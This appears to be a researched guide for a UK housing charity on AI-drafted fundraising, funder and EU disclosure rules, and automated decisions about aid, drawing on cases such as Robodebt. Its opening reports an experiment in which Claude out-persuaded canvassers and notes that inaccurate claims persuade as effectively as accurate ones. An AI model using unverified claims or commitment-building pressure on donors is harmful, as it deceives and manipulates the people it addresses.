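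The canvassers raised 6.6p more per person than the unrelated chat did, and Claude raised 21.3p more, about three times the canvassers' increase. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Claude persuaded more people to give, and its donors also gave more on average.

The researchers had instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This is a legitimate way to persuade someone if the facts are true, but readers can't be relied on to notice when they aren't. In the team's experiments on political opinions, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Larkgate should therefore check sentences such as "£30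 pays a family's emergency rent" most carefully, because they may well bring in money whether or not they are true.

Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers at getting them to plan how they would act and at building from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of being convinced. Still, a reviewer of a fundraising chatbot's test conversations should look for both techniques and check that the chatbot accepts a refusal.

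The experiment is weaker evidence about emailed appeals, because an email can't respond to a reader's doubts and participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

In an experiment on political opinions, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters coached by the researchers. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and messages of about 55 words, instead of its usual 294. As a safeguard, Larkgate could set the same limits on a fundraising chatbot, though the researchers did not test their effect on donations.

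### Checking images, rights and legality

In 2023, Amnesty International published AI-generated images of protests in Colombia to illustrate posts about human rights abuses. Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images* reports that a small line in the corner identified the images as AI illustrations, and that Amnesty removed the posts after an outcry. According to USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors*, Amnesty said that it had avoided photographs because showing real faces would have exposed protesters to reprisals, and that it had never meant to create images that people could mistake for real life.

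Critics worried about the effect of AI images on genuine evidence. In PetaPixel's *‘It Devalues Photographers’: Amnesty Deletes AI Images After Backlash* (2023), Sam Gregory, head of the human rights network WITNESS, said such images put the pressure on journalists and human rights defenders to "prove real". He added that a government could prepare the public to dismiss real footage as fake.

Amnesty could have tested the images by showing them for a few seconds, at phone size, to people who had not seen the label. If some had mistaken the images for photographs, the label would not have been enough. An obvious drawing would have protected the protesters just as well. A charity can use the same test if it uses AI images to spare its beneficiaries from being photographed, as Furniture Bank in Toronto did in 2022, according to Koshy.

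The communications manager also needs permission from the owners of any photographs or logos in the appeal, even if an AI tool has altered them. The law requires registered charities in England and Wales with an annual income above £10,000 to include certain information in fundraising documents, and a model may leave it out. Many appeals also count as advertising, so they must follow the advertising codes as well as the Fundraising Regulator's code.

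### Approving the final version and any later edit

The manager should approve exactly what recipients will see, including the subject line, the images and the suggested donation amounts. Staff often write these separately from the main text, so the earlier steps can easily leave them out. The draft should come with its list of sources, and the manager should open a few, starting with those for the claims that would do the most harm if wrong. The manager also needs to review the appeal early enough to stop it. If the email is due out in ten minutes, a manager who finds a doubtful figure will be tempted to let it through.

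A small edit to an approved text can introduce a claim that nobody has checked. Suppose someone asks the model to shorten an approved appeal, and "grants to 318 households" becomes "saved 318 homes". The number is still right, but Larkgate has no evidence that the grants saved those homes. If a person changes one sentence by hand, software that compares the two versions will show the change, and only that sentence needs rechecking. If a model rewrites the text, someone should compare every claim with the approved version. Translations and shorter versions for social media need the same full comparison.

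### An appeal and a funder report

Suppose the drafting tool produces this appeal for Larkgate:

> Last winter, Larkgate kept 412 families in their homes. Maria, a mother of two on Easton Road, was three days from eviction. "You saved my children," she told us. This year, demand has doubled. Just £30 pays a family's emergency rent, and every penny goes to our hardship fund. If you look away, a child will sleep outside tonight. Give before midnight.

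The 62-word draft contains 12 claims to check, four of them in the sentence about Maria. A current model with the right files would rarely get so many wrong at once, but each of these errors is worth looking for.

| Claim in the draft | What the check finds | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 412 families kept in their homes (two claims) | The fund gave grants to 318 households, and nobody recorded how many kept their homes | Fundraiser, from the database |
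| Maria, two children, Easton Road, three days from eviction (four claims) | She has one child, had nine days left, and agreed only to an anonymous story | Caseworker |
| "You saved my children" | The file contains no such words | Caseworker |
| Demand has doubled | Monthly applications rose from 960 to 1,200, or 25% | Fundraiser, from the database |
| £30 pays a family's emergency rent | The average grant is £640 | Finance manager |
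| Every penny goes to the hardship fund | Gifts go into general funds, which also pay for advice staff | Finance manager |
| A child will sleep outside tonight | Larkgate has no evidence for this, and it blames the reader | Colleague reading for pressure |
| Give before midnight | There is no deadline | Colleague reading for pressure |

After the check, the head of fundraising approves this version:

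> Last winter, our hardship fund gave grants to 318 households at risk of losing their homes. One went to a mother we'll call Maria, who was nine days from eviction. We now receive 1,200 applications a month, a quarter more than a year ago. Your gift will support all our work with people facing homelessness, including the hardship fund. If you can give £30, it will help.

This version is less dramatic and may raise less money, but Larkgate has evidence for every claim in it.

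Suppose the model drafts a report to the foundation that includes the sentence "We supported 540 tenants, exceeding our target of 500, and 92% were still in their homes six months later." The programme manager finds that 540 is the number of cases. Some tenants came back for help, so Larkgate supported only 470 different people and missed its target. The 92% is accurate, but only for the 125 tenants who answered a survey, and Larkgate doesn't know what happened to the other 345. The corrected report should give the 470 and the missed target, and say that 115 of the 125 tenants who answered the survey were still in their homes.

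Tracing claims can't reveal what a draft has left out. A model may omit an underspend or a cancelled workshop because nobody mentioned it in the prompt, or because such reports usually emphasise success. The programme manager should therefore also check that the report covers each target and condition in the grant agreement. The finance manager does the same with the budget.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

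An appeal needs permission from the people in it, a legal check and a manager's approval, whether or not AI drafted it. Most of the extra work with an AI draft is in tracing facts, which a human writer does while looking them up. If a fundraiser has 12 claims to trace, it may seem quicker to write the appeal without AI.

Suppose an appeal takes three hours to research and write by hand. With the model, the fundraiser spends 20 minutes on the prompt and editing, then an hour tracing the 12 claims at five minutes each. If the other checks take 40 minutes either way, Larkgate saves an hour and 40 minutes per appeal. These times are assumptions, and the saving depends heavily on how quickly the fundraiser can trace a claim. If a 60-claim funder report takes ten hours by hand and one hour to draft with AI, the saving disappears once tracing takes nine minutes per claim. AI may save no time on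 a two-line note to a donor.

The best way to make tracing faster is to do some of it in advance. Larkgate can keep a dated sheet of figures, stories and quotations that the responsible staff have confirmed, and tell the model to use nothing else. If matching a claim to the sheet takes one minute, the appeal needs 12 minutes of tracing instead of 60. The fundraiser still has to compare each sentence with the sheet, because the model can attach a correct figure to the wrong year. The sheet also needs an owner who removes old figures and the stories of people who withdraw their permission.

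Larkgate could time ten drafts of each kind with the model and ten without it, including the time spent on all the checks. If the model saves no time on one kind of text, Larkgate's fundraisers should write that text themselves.

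## Telling funders and the public that AI was used

Once Larkgate has checked and approved an AI-drafted text, it still has to decide whether to tell readers that AI helped write it. EU law determines the answer for some content that reaches people in the EU, and many funders have their own rules for applications and reports. For most appeals and letters, Larkgate can choose, and experiments suggest that telling donors about AI use can reduce what they give.

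### When EU law requires a label on text

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires organisations to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must also disclose deep fakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that people could mistake for the real thing. Text, but not deep fakes, is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility, meaning legal responsibility for publishing it.

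The rule can apply to a UK charity. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on July 20, it covers organisations outside the EU that direct or authorise the distribution of their AI content there. Larkgate would have to comply if it sent a newsletter to supporters in Ireland, but not if the newsletter reached Ireland in a way it could neither foresee nor control. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the best indication of how regulators will read it.

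A text falls under the rule only if it is published, informs the public and concerns a matter of public interest. The European Commission treats text as published if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people could read it, at once or over time. Private correspondence, internal documents and messages to a small closed group don't count. Text informs the public if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, which excludes short texts with little such content. A matter is of public interest if it is relevant to society, even if only locally, and merits public debate or scrutiny. The Commission's examples include public services, fundamental rights and public health, so most of what a housing charity writes about homelessness would meet this condition.

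It is less clear whether an email to 20,000 supporters counts as published. The charity knows who is on the list, but the list has many unrelated recipients and anyone can join. Larkgate should assume the rule covers its newsletters, since properly checking them would exempt them anyway.

### What counts as review

The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. It must include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible person or body, such as an editor-in-chief, can in practice approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It is not enough to have a spelling check, a review by another AI system, a quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content, or a written policy that nobody applies.

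Larkgate's six-step check should meet this standard if the reviewers know the subject. A fundraiser can check a figure against the database but may not be able to judge a paragraph on housing law, so a housing adviser should read that paragraph.

The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after approval, such as shortening or translating an article. Larkgate would then have to review the new version or label it.

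Editorial responsibility can belong to an individual or to the organisation. The Commission expects the organisation to publish the name and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or post somewhere easy to find. A charity that checks every article thoroughly could still fall short if its website doesn't show who is responsible.

### Procedures and records

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which came out on June 10, 2026. According to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission judged on July 8 that the code adequately covers the obligations, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that view the next day. By November 18, 219 organisations had signed the section for users of AI systems, according to the European Commission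 (2026).

In Commitment 4 of the code, signatories promise to have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. Media companies can rely on their existing procedures. Everyone else's policy must contain at least the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the measures and staff that ensure the review takes place. It can be proportionate to the organisation's size, so Larkgate's could fit on one page:

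> The head of communications (name, email address) holds editorial responsibility for our website and newsletters. Before publication, the author traces every claim to a source, a housing adviser reads anything about law or policy, and the head of communications approves the final version. The deputy director approves it when the head of communications is away.

The code does not require signatories to document the review of each text. Larkgate should keep a record anyway, because the policy alone is not evidence that anyone reviewed a particular article, and the Fundraising Regulator already asks for a record where the risk justifies one. Organisations that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, and the European Commission suggests they compare their own measures with the code's.

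If nobody has reviewed a text, the label has to be visible without a click, for example beside the headline. The code specifies the capital letters "AI" as the label's main element and provides free icons. In user tests, versions that added a word such as "modified" were clearer than the letters alone.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is the lower of the two, so if Larkgate counted as one and had a turnover of €2 million, it could be fined up to €60,000. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional.

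### Realistic images, audio and video

Human review does not exempt a deep fake from the label. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist. A realistic AI-generated picture of an invented tenant is therefore a deep fake, even if it looks like nobody in particular and Larkgate did not intend to deceive anyone.

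The organisation has to consider everyone it can expect to see the image, including children, older people and others who know little about AI. An image that would fool only these groups may still be a deep fake. Cartoons and minor edits, such as better lighting or the removal of a passer-by, generally are not deep fakes. Changing a tenant's face to hide her identity would probably create one if the new face looked real, but blurring it would not.

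Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional may carry a less intrusive label. A fundraising image about real homelessness is unlikely to qualify, because content that is both informative and creative is treated as informative. The label must also be hard to overlook, so an invisible watermark isn't enough, and a small line in the corner, like the one on Amnesty's images of Colombia, might not be either.

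### Four items at Larkgate

The table assumes that Larkgate knows each item will reach people in the EU.

| Item | Does Article 50(4) apply? | What Larkgate should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private letter to one donor | No, because correspondence is not published | Check it as usual, with no legal need for a label |
| Web article on homelessness policy | Yes | Review it and publish who holds editorial responsibility, or label it |
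| Advertisement asking for donations | Depends on what the text claims | Review the text, which removes the need for a label either way |
| AI-made photograph of a client | Yes, as a deep fake | Label the image, even after a manager has approved it |

The advertisement is the hardest to classify. The guidelines exclude the text of a company's advertisement if it makes no claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability, but they give no example from a charity. The rule probably doesn't cover "Please give £10 to Larkgate this winter", but it probably does cover "Evictions have doubled since the council closed its advice service", because that sentence informs readers about a public service.

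The rule on deep fakes applies whether or not the content is published. One of the Commission's examples is a video in which an artificial version of a chief executive congratulates employees. So if Larkgate puts an AI-made photograph of a client in a private donor letter, it must label the photograph even though the letter needs no label.

### What funders ask

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has one of the strictest policies. NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled individual researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Starting with the September 25, 2025 deadline, it stopped accepting applications as an applicant's original ideas if AI had "substantially developed" them or any section of them. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) adds that the agency will not consider such applications. NIH also limits each researcher to six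 applications a year, which only 1.3% of applicants exceeded in 2024.

The NIH notice allows limited help from AI but does not define "substantially developed", so universities have to interpret the phrase when they ask researchers to certify compliance. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, requires its researchers to certify that the application contains their own original ideas and that AI did not substantially develop any section. Careful review can exempt an article from the EU's label, but it would not make the ideas in an AI-written section the researcher's own.

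British research funders are more permissive. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, sets out its policy in *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. The health foundation Wellcome has a very similar policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*. Both prohibit applicants from generating an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". They give the same examples of substantive use, such as summarising data or generating an abstract, and of minimal use, such as improving the English or reducing the word count. UKRI lists substantive uses that applicants "could" declare, while Wellcome requires applicants to declare them. Neither funder lets the declaration affect its assessment of the application. Seven bodies, including UKRI and Wellcome, revised the Research Funders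 Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* in June 2026. It describes acknowledging AI outputs as best practice.

Larkgate is more likely to apply to funders of community work. The National Lottery Community Fund's *Using artificial intelligence tools in funding applications* allows AI and doesn't ask applicants to declare it, but warns that generic text may put them at a disadvantage. Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Using AI in your work with us* also accepts AI in applications, and adds a rule for reports. Biodiversity Challenge Funds (2026), from a group of conservation funds, has the most detailed requirements. It allows applicants to use AI to draft text from a project's own evidence, but prohibits them from copying its output verbatim or using it to invent results or citations.

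| Funder | What the applicant or grantee declares | Who answers for errors, and possible penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | The notice requires no separate AI declaration, but a university may require a certificate | The researcher and institution, with penalties up to termination of the grant and a misconduct referral |
| UKRI | Substantive use, as an expectation | The applicant, with penalties for misconduct that include an indefinite ban and repayment of unspent money |
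| Wellcome | Substantive use, as a requirement | The applicant, with an investigation of suspected misuse |
| Paul Hamlyn Foundation | AI outputs in reports | The applicant, for accuracy and honesty |
| The National Lottery Community Fund | Nothing | The applicant should verify all AI content |
| Biodiversity Challenge Funds | Whether AI was used and, if so, which tools, for what, and how people checked the output, in both applications and reports | The applicant, with penalties up to termination of the grant for falsification |

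None of these funders accepts an AI system's mistake as an excuse, and smaller funders take the same view. Suffolk Community Foundation's *Use of AI Tools in Funding Applications and Reporting* (2025) holds applicants responsible for accuracy and tells charities never to use AI to create or alter quotations. Greggs Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2026) allow charities to draft parts of a monitoring report with AI, but not to use it to fabricate or estimate data.

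If its foundation asks for a declaration, Larkgate could write:

> We used an AI system to draft sections 2 and 4 of this report from our monitoring data. The programme manager checked every figure against our case records and approved the final version.

The second sentence must be true. If the programme manager only skimmed the report, Larkgate has made a false statement to its funder and may also have given it a wrong figure. The Biodiversity Challenge Funds ask applicants who used AI to confirm that they verified all its outputs, so whoever confirms this needs to know that someone checked them all.

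Larkgate should also record which tool it used, which sections the tool drafted and who checked them, even when a funder doesn't ask for disclosure. Policies change, and both NIH and Paul Hamlyn Foundation mention software that identifies AI-written text. Such software can mistake human writing for AI writing, and dated drafts would help Larkgate answer a false accusation. Some funders are also adding checks that don't depend on the text. In October 2026, UKRI began introducing measures that include interviewing applicants for higher-risk awards, who will struggle if they don't understand their own proposal.

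### How donors react

In a charitable fundraising experiment, Niu, Wang and colleagues, in *AI helps until you say it does*, gave participants letters written by AI or by people. People had edited some of the AI letters, and AI had edited some of the human ones. The AI and human letters increased donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when the researchers disclosed that AI had been involved, even if it had only edited a letter written by a person.

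A label on an image can have a similar effect. *1 Fundraising finding*, a summary by MarketSmart, which sells marketing services to charities, describes a 2026 Facebook test in which two groups saw the same appeal and image. Clicks were about 25% lower in the group that also saw a note that AI had generated the image. In another experiment, people who learned that a charity had used AI to write an appeal said they were less likely to give than people who believed staff had written it, and they found the charity less authentic and sincere. Clicks and stated intentions are weaker evidence than donations, but both results agree with those from the letters.

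When a charity wants to persuade the public of a problem, disclosing AI use may reduce support for its cause as well as donations. Across four studies of environmental appeals, Verdi, Moeini-Jazani and Schwarz (2025), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, found that disclosure reduced people's perception of the risk from climate change and their support for action.

An AI fundraiser may not always be at a disadvantage. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes three studies of the narrator's voice. In the first, researchers randomly assigned 345 people to versions of an appeal for a fictional sick girl, told in the first or third person and attributed to a human or an AI fundraiser. The researchers suggest that a first-person story from an AI can feel intimate without arousing the suspicion that a human narrator would. Larkgate could rarely use this finding, because a first-person story about a tenant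 would need the tenant's own words.

Claude raised more money than professional canvassers in an experiment, but the experiment did not test the effect of telling people they were dealing with AI. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A real fundraising chatbot in the EU might therefore have a smaller advantage over canvassers.

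### What people say about AI images

In March 2026, researchers at the University of East Anglia published a study of 171 AI-generated images and more than 400 public comments on the campaigns that used them. The images came from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International and WWF, and nearly 70% looked like photographs. Of the comments, 141 were about authenticity or the ethics of AI, 122 criticised the technical quality, and only 80 discussed the humanitarian issue.

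The study found that 85% of the images had a suitable caption, but that captions did not prevent a backlash. Where a campaign had not disclosed its use of AI, commenters focused on whether the images were real. *Artificial authenticity* (2026), an article from Bond, the UK network of international development charities, concludes that the charitable cause was "lost in the noise".

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The study has no comparison group of comments on ordinary photographs, which may also attract few remarks about the cause. People who comment are not typical of donors, and the study did not measure donations. The results do show what a charity's social media staff may have to deal with after posting an AI image.

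The 85% is also a poor guide to how many charities disclose AI images, because researchers can easily miss a realistic image that has no caption. In *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven’t Told Anyone* (Bracegirdle, 2026), the founder of a storytelling company reports that smaller charities in particular were using AI images regularly. Her evidence comes from asking communications teams, so it can't provide a reliable percentage either.

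The wider public is divided over charities using AI-generated images or videos. In a poll reported in Ethical Marketing News' *Charities risk losing public trust if AI helps decide who gets support*, 40% of people found this acceptable and 31% found it unacceptable. Older people, who are often a charity's most important donors, were less accepting.

### Whether to disclose if it lowers giving

If disclosing AI use to donors reduces donations, a charity may have less money for the people it helps, but without disclosure it may be raising money from people who would have refused to give had they known.

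The main argument for always disclosing is that donors are entitled to information that would change their decision. The experiments strengthen this argument by showing that many people do care whether AI was used. Some also object to AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the University of East Anglia study, commenters criticised WWF Denmark for promoting sustainability with energy-intensive tools.

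The main argument against disclosure is that charities have never told donors who drafted a letter, even when an outside agency wrote it. A note about AI also doesn't show whether the facts are right, and it may make readers doubt figures that staff have checked. In the experiment by Niu and colleagues, disclosure was just as damaging when AI had only edited a letter written by a person. A charity that discloses using AI to fix grammar could lose donations while telling donors very little.

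Whether to disclose AI use depends largely on what readers would wrongly believe without the note. If a model drafted an accurate paragraph about 318 grants, readers will have no false belief about Larkgate's work. But if a model made the photograph beside it, they will think the woman in it exists, and if a model invented the chief executive's memory of meeting her, they will think the meeting happened. A label would solve the problem with the photograph, but the invented memory should be removed. EU law makes a similar distinction, allowing review to replace the label on text but not on a deep fake.

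NewNeuroMarketing, which summarises earlier studies of AI images in charity advertisements, recommends giving the ethical reason for an image alongside the AI label, such as protecting children's privacy. This could help, but the reason has to be true. Researchers at the University of East Anglia found that donors often rejected artificial images even when the images protected someone's privacy. They recommend that charities involve the communities concerned in writing the prompts and approving the images. Larkgate could also use an image that is obviously a drawing, which would need no label.

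Larkgate can avoid the dilemma by writing the appeal without AI. Suppose an appeal normally raises £10,000 and disclosure would cut that by 25%, as it cut clicks on Facebook. Larkgate would lose £2,500 to save an hour and 40 minutes of staff time, worth about £33 at £20 an hour. On these figures, using AI and disclosing it is worthwhile only if disclosure cuts donations by less than about 0.3%. A fundraiser should probably write any appeal on which Larkgate would feel obliged to disclose AI use.

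Hiding AI use is also becoming riskier. Since December 2, 2026, when a transitional period for existing systems ended, Article 50(2) has required providers of all generative AI systems it covers to mark their output in a way that software can detect. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the part of the European Commission's code that calls for invisible watermarks, including in text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Watermarks are less reliable in text than in images, and providers may restrict the detection tools to verified experts, but a charity still should not assume that nobody will find out.

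For most charities, a sensible policy is to label every realistic AI image, give funders the information they ask for, and leave individual labels off text that a knowledgeable person has checked. A public page can explain what the charity uses AI for and who approves the results. Staff should answer honestly if a donor asks whether a particular letter was drafted with AI.

Larkgate can measure how a note affects its own donors by sending the same approved appeal to all 20,000 supporters and adding the note for a randomly chosen half. If 200 of the 10,000 people without the note give and only 150 of the 10,000 with it do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference between 200 and 180 could easily be due to chance, so Larkgate would have to repeat the test over several appeals to detect an effect that small.

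## Reasons for and against letting AI alone decide about people

A donor who dislikes AI-written appeals can stop giving, but someone who needs help with the rent must accept whatever method the organisation uses to decide. Critics of solely automated decisions give four main reasons for involving a person, but only some of these reasons require a person to read every case.

### Four arguments for requiring a person

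The simplest argument against letting AI decide alone is that it may lack a fact that would change the decision. A person can notice the gap and ask about it, so a person should review the case before the decision takes effect. But a caseworker with ten minutes and the same form may know no more than the system, and some systems can now ask questions too.

Another argument is that an organisation owes people a hearing. Losing a home or an income is serious, so whoever makes the decision should let the person respond. The response is pointless unless the listener can understand it and change the decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which is about courts, argues that a hearing is valuable because it corrects errors and because it respects the person's dignity, even if the result stays the same. It is harder to show that the listener must be human. Psyche's *What should you do when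 a machine’s decision does you wrong* contrasts people, who can respond to new arguments, with mechanical processes, which can't. That is true of a fixed score, but a current language model can follow an argument and revise its answer.

The argument from accountability is that someone must explain a wrong decision, correct it and face the consequences. Software can't face consequences, so a person has to be responsible. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, regard this as the main reason for human intervention, though they warn that such intervention is not enough without wider governance. The argument shows that someone must answer for the system, but that person could be a director who doesn't review individual cases.

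Finally, an automated system repeats a faulty rule in every case, as Larkgate's scoring system does with applicants staying on friends' sofas. If several caseworkers decide instead, one of them might notice that the rule doesn't fit. But if they have to apply the rule anyway, they will repeat the error too.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Its purpose was to find people who had received too much in benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps:

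1. The system took a person's annual income from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those fortnights. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in total.

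This was not a rare case. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) points out that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, and that the officials and ministers in charge should have seen the problem. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging alone could not show that they did.

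Robodebt strongly supports the argument about missing facts. The system needed fortnightly earnings but had only annual ones, so even a far more sophisticated model could only have estimated them. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that the scheme reduced human investigation of the discrepancies, during which someone could have asked for payslips.

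The scheme let people respond with evidence, but the court observed that many were vulnerable and poorly equipped to understand or challenge the debts. A chance to respond does little to help if the agency assumes the debt is real and leaves the person to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

Robodebt also shows the limits of reviewing individual cases. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government continued the scheme despite legal advice that it was unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. The tribunals had found the fault in individual cases, but the agency kept applying the rule to everyone else.

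Accountability came late and was incomplete. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, and it did not have enough admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

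### Michigan's fraud system, with and without staff

The US state of Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructs the process from court documents and interviews with lawyers. MiDAS searched employer and claimant records and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that the person might have had no reason to check, and allowed ten days for a reply. A letter charging the person with fraud followed. After a 30-day appeal period, the state began taking money from wages and tax refunds. Undark puts the typical bill at about five times the original benefits, because the state added interest and fines of 400%.

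MiDAS is especially useful as evidence because the agency later reviewed two groups of cases, one decided by the computer alone and one that an investigator had also handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for cases in which nobody had appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
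| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The 85% figure is better because it covers all the computer-only cases.

Findings were about half as likely to be wrong when an investigator took part. Some of that difference may be due to the cases themselves, because nobody assigned them at random and investigators may have received the ones with more evidence. The figures also don't cover fraud that MiDAS missed. People could still owe money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, they had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, and wage records don't show intent.

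A 44% reversal rate is still terrible, and the agency's interim figures help to explain it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) lists the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which made it look as if they had worked in weeks when they hadn't. This bad rule is nearly the same mistake as in Robodebt, and staff had not corrected it. Another 22.5% of the reversals depended on facts that were missing at the time, which the agency either learned when it reached the claimant (15%) or received after the decision (7.5%).

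The state had to refund more than US$20.8 million after the reviews. Claimants also won a US$20 million settlement but waited nearly nine years for it, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials examined the families a system had flagged, and many of those families still suffered severe harm. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority later judged discriminatory.

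Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. They knew the system had marked a family as suspicious but could not tell whether the reason was a strange invoice or a foreign passport, so they had no good way to disagree with it.

The repayment rules were also harsh. If parents could not prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit instead of only the part in doubt. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had debts they could not pay, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

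In the Dutch case, human investigators, not the model, started some of the worst incidents by stopping payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. The case is therefore evidence that having a person in the process is not enough to make it safe, and that removing the algorithm would not have been enough to make it fair. A reviewer needs to know the reasons for a score and have the power to choose a milder outcome than the rule prescribes.

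### The case for letting the system decide

Requiring a human decision makes sense only if people decide well, and there is a lot of evidence that they often don't. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes what happened after the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines, which were a simple formula. The added discretion made sentences differ sharply more between judges. One study found that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

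Statistical prediction is also often more accurate than expert judgement. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, but a tired or worried person may not. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases that estimated machine forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. In other studies, probation officers who overrode a statistical risk score made the predictions less accurate overall.

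Delay can do as much harm as a wrong refusal. Suppose Larkgate's caseworkers have time to read 300 of the 1,200 applications that arrive each month, and take them in order of arrival. After two months, 1,800 applications are waiting, and someone who applies then will wait six months. If that person faces eviction next week, a careful human decision will come too late. The charity could hire more staff, but their salaries might have to come out of the hardship fund.

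Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that arguments of this kind oversimplify the comparison, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a good reply when the question is who most deserves help, but much less convincing when it is whether someone's income is below £20,000.

### How far a diagnosis resembles a decision about aid

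One of the strongest recent results in favour of AI comes from medicine. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

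The system in the study chose what to ask next rather than just scoring a fixed form. This weakens the claim that only a person can find the facts missing from an aid application. An AI interviewer at Larkgate could ask an applicant without a landlord's letter where she slept last night.

But deciding who gets aid differs from diagnosis in three ways. A simulated case has a known right answer, whereas nobody can look up whether a family of five in a damp flat should come before a man in a hostel. A simulated patient gives the information in the case, but a real applicant may be too ashamed, confused or afraid to mention a violent partner. And unlike a diagnosis, a grant from a limited fund leaves less for the next person.

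The medical result is therefore good evidence that AI can establish facts and apply expert knowledge to them, but weak evidence that it should choose between people whose needs differ in kind. Larkgate could have an AI interviewer collect the facts for its hardship fund and let caseworkers set the order of priority.

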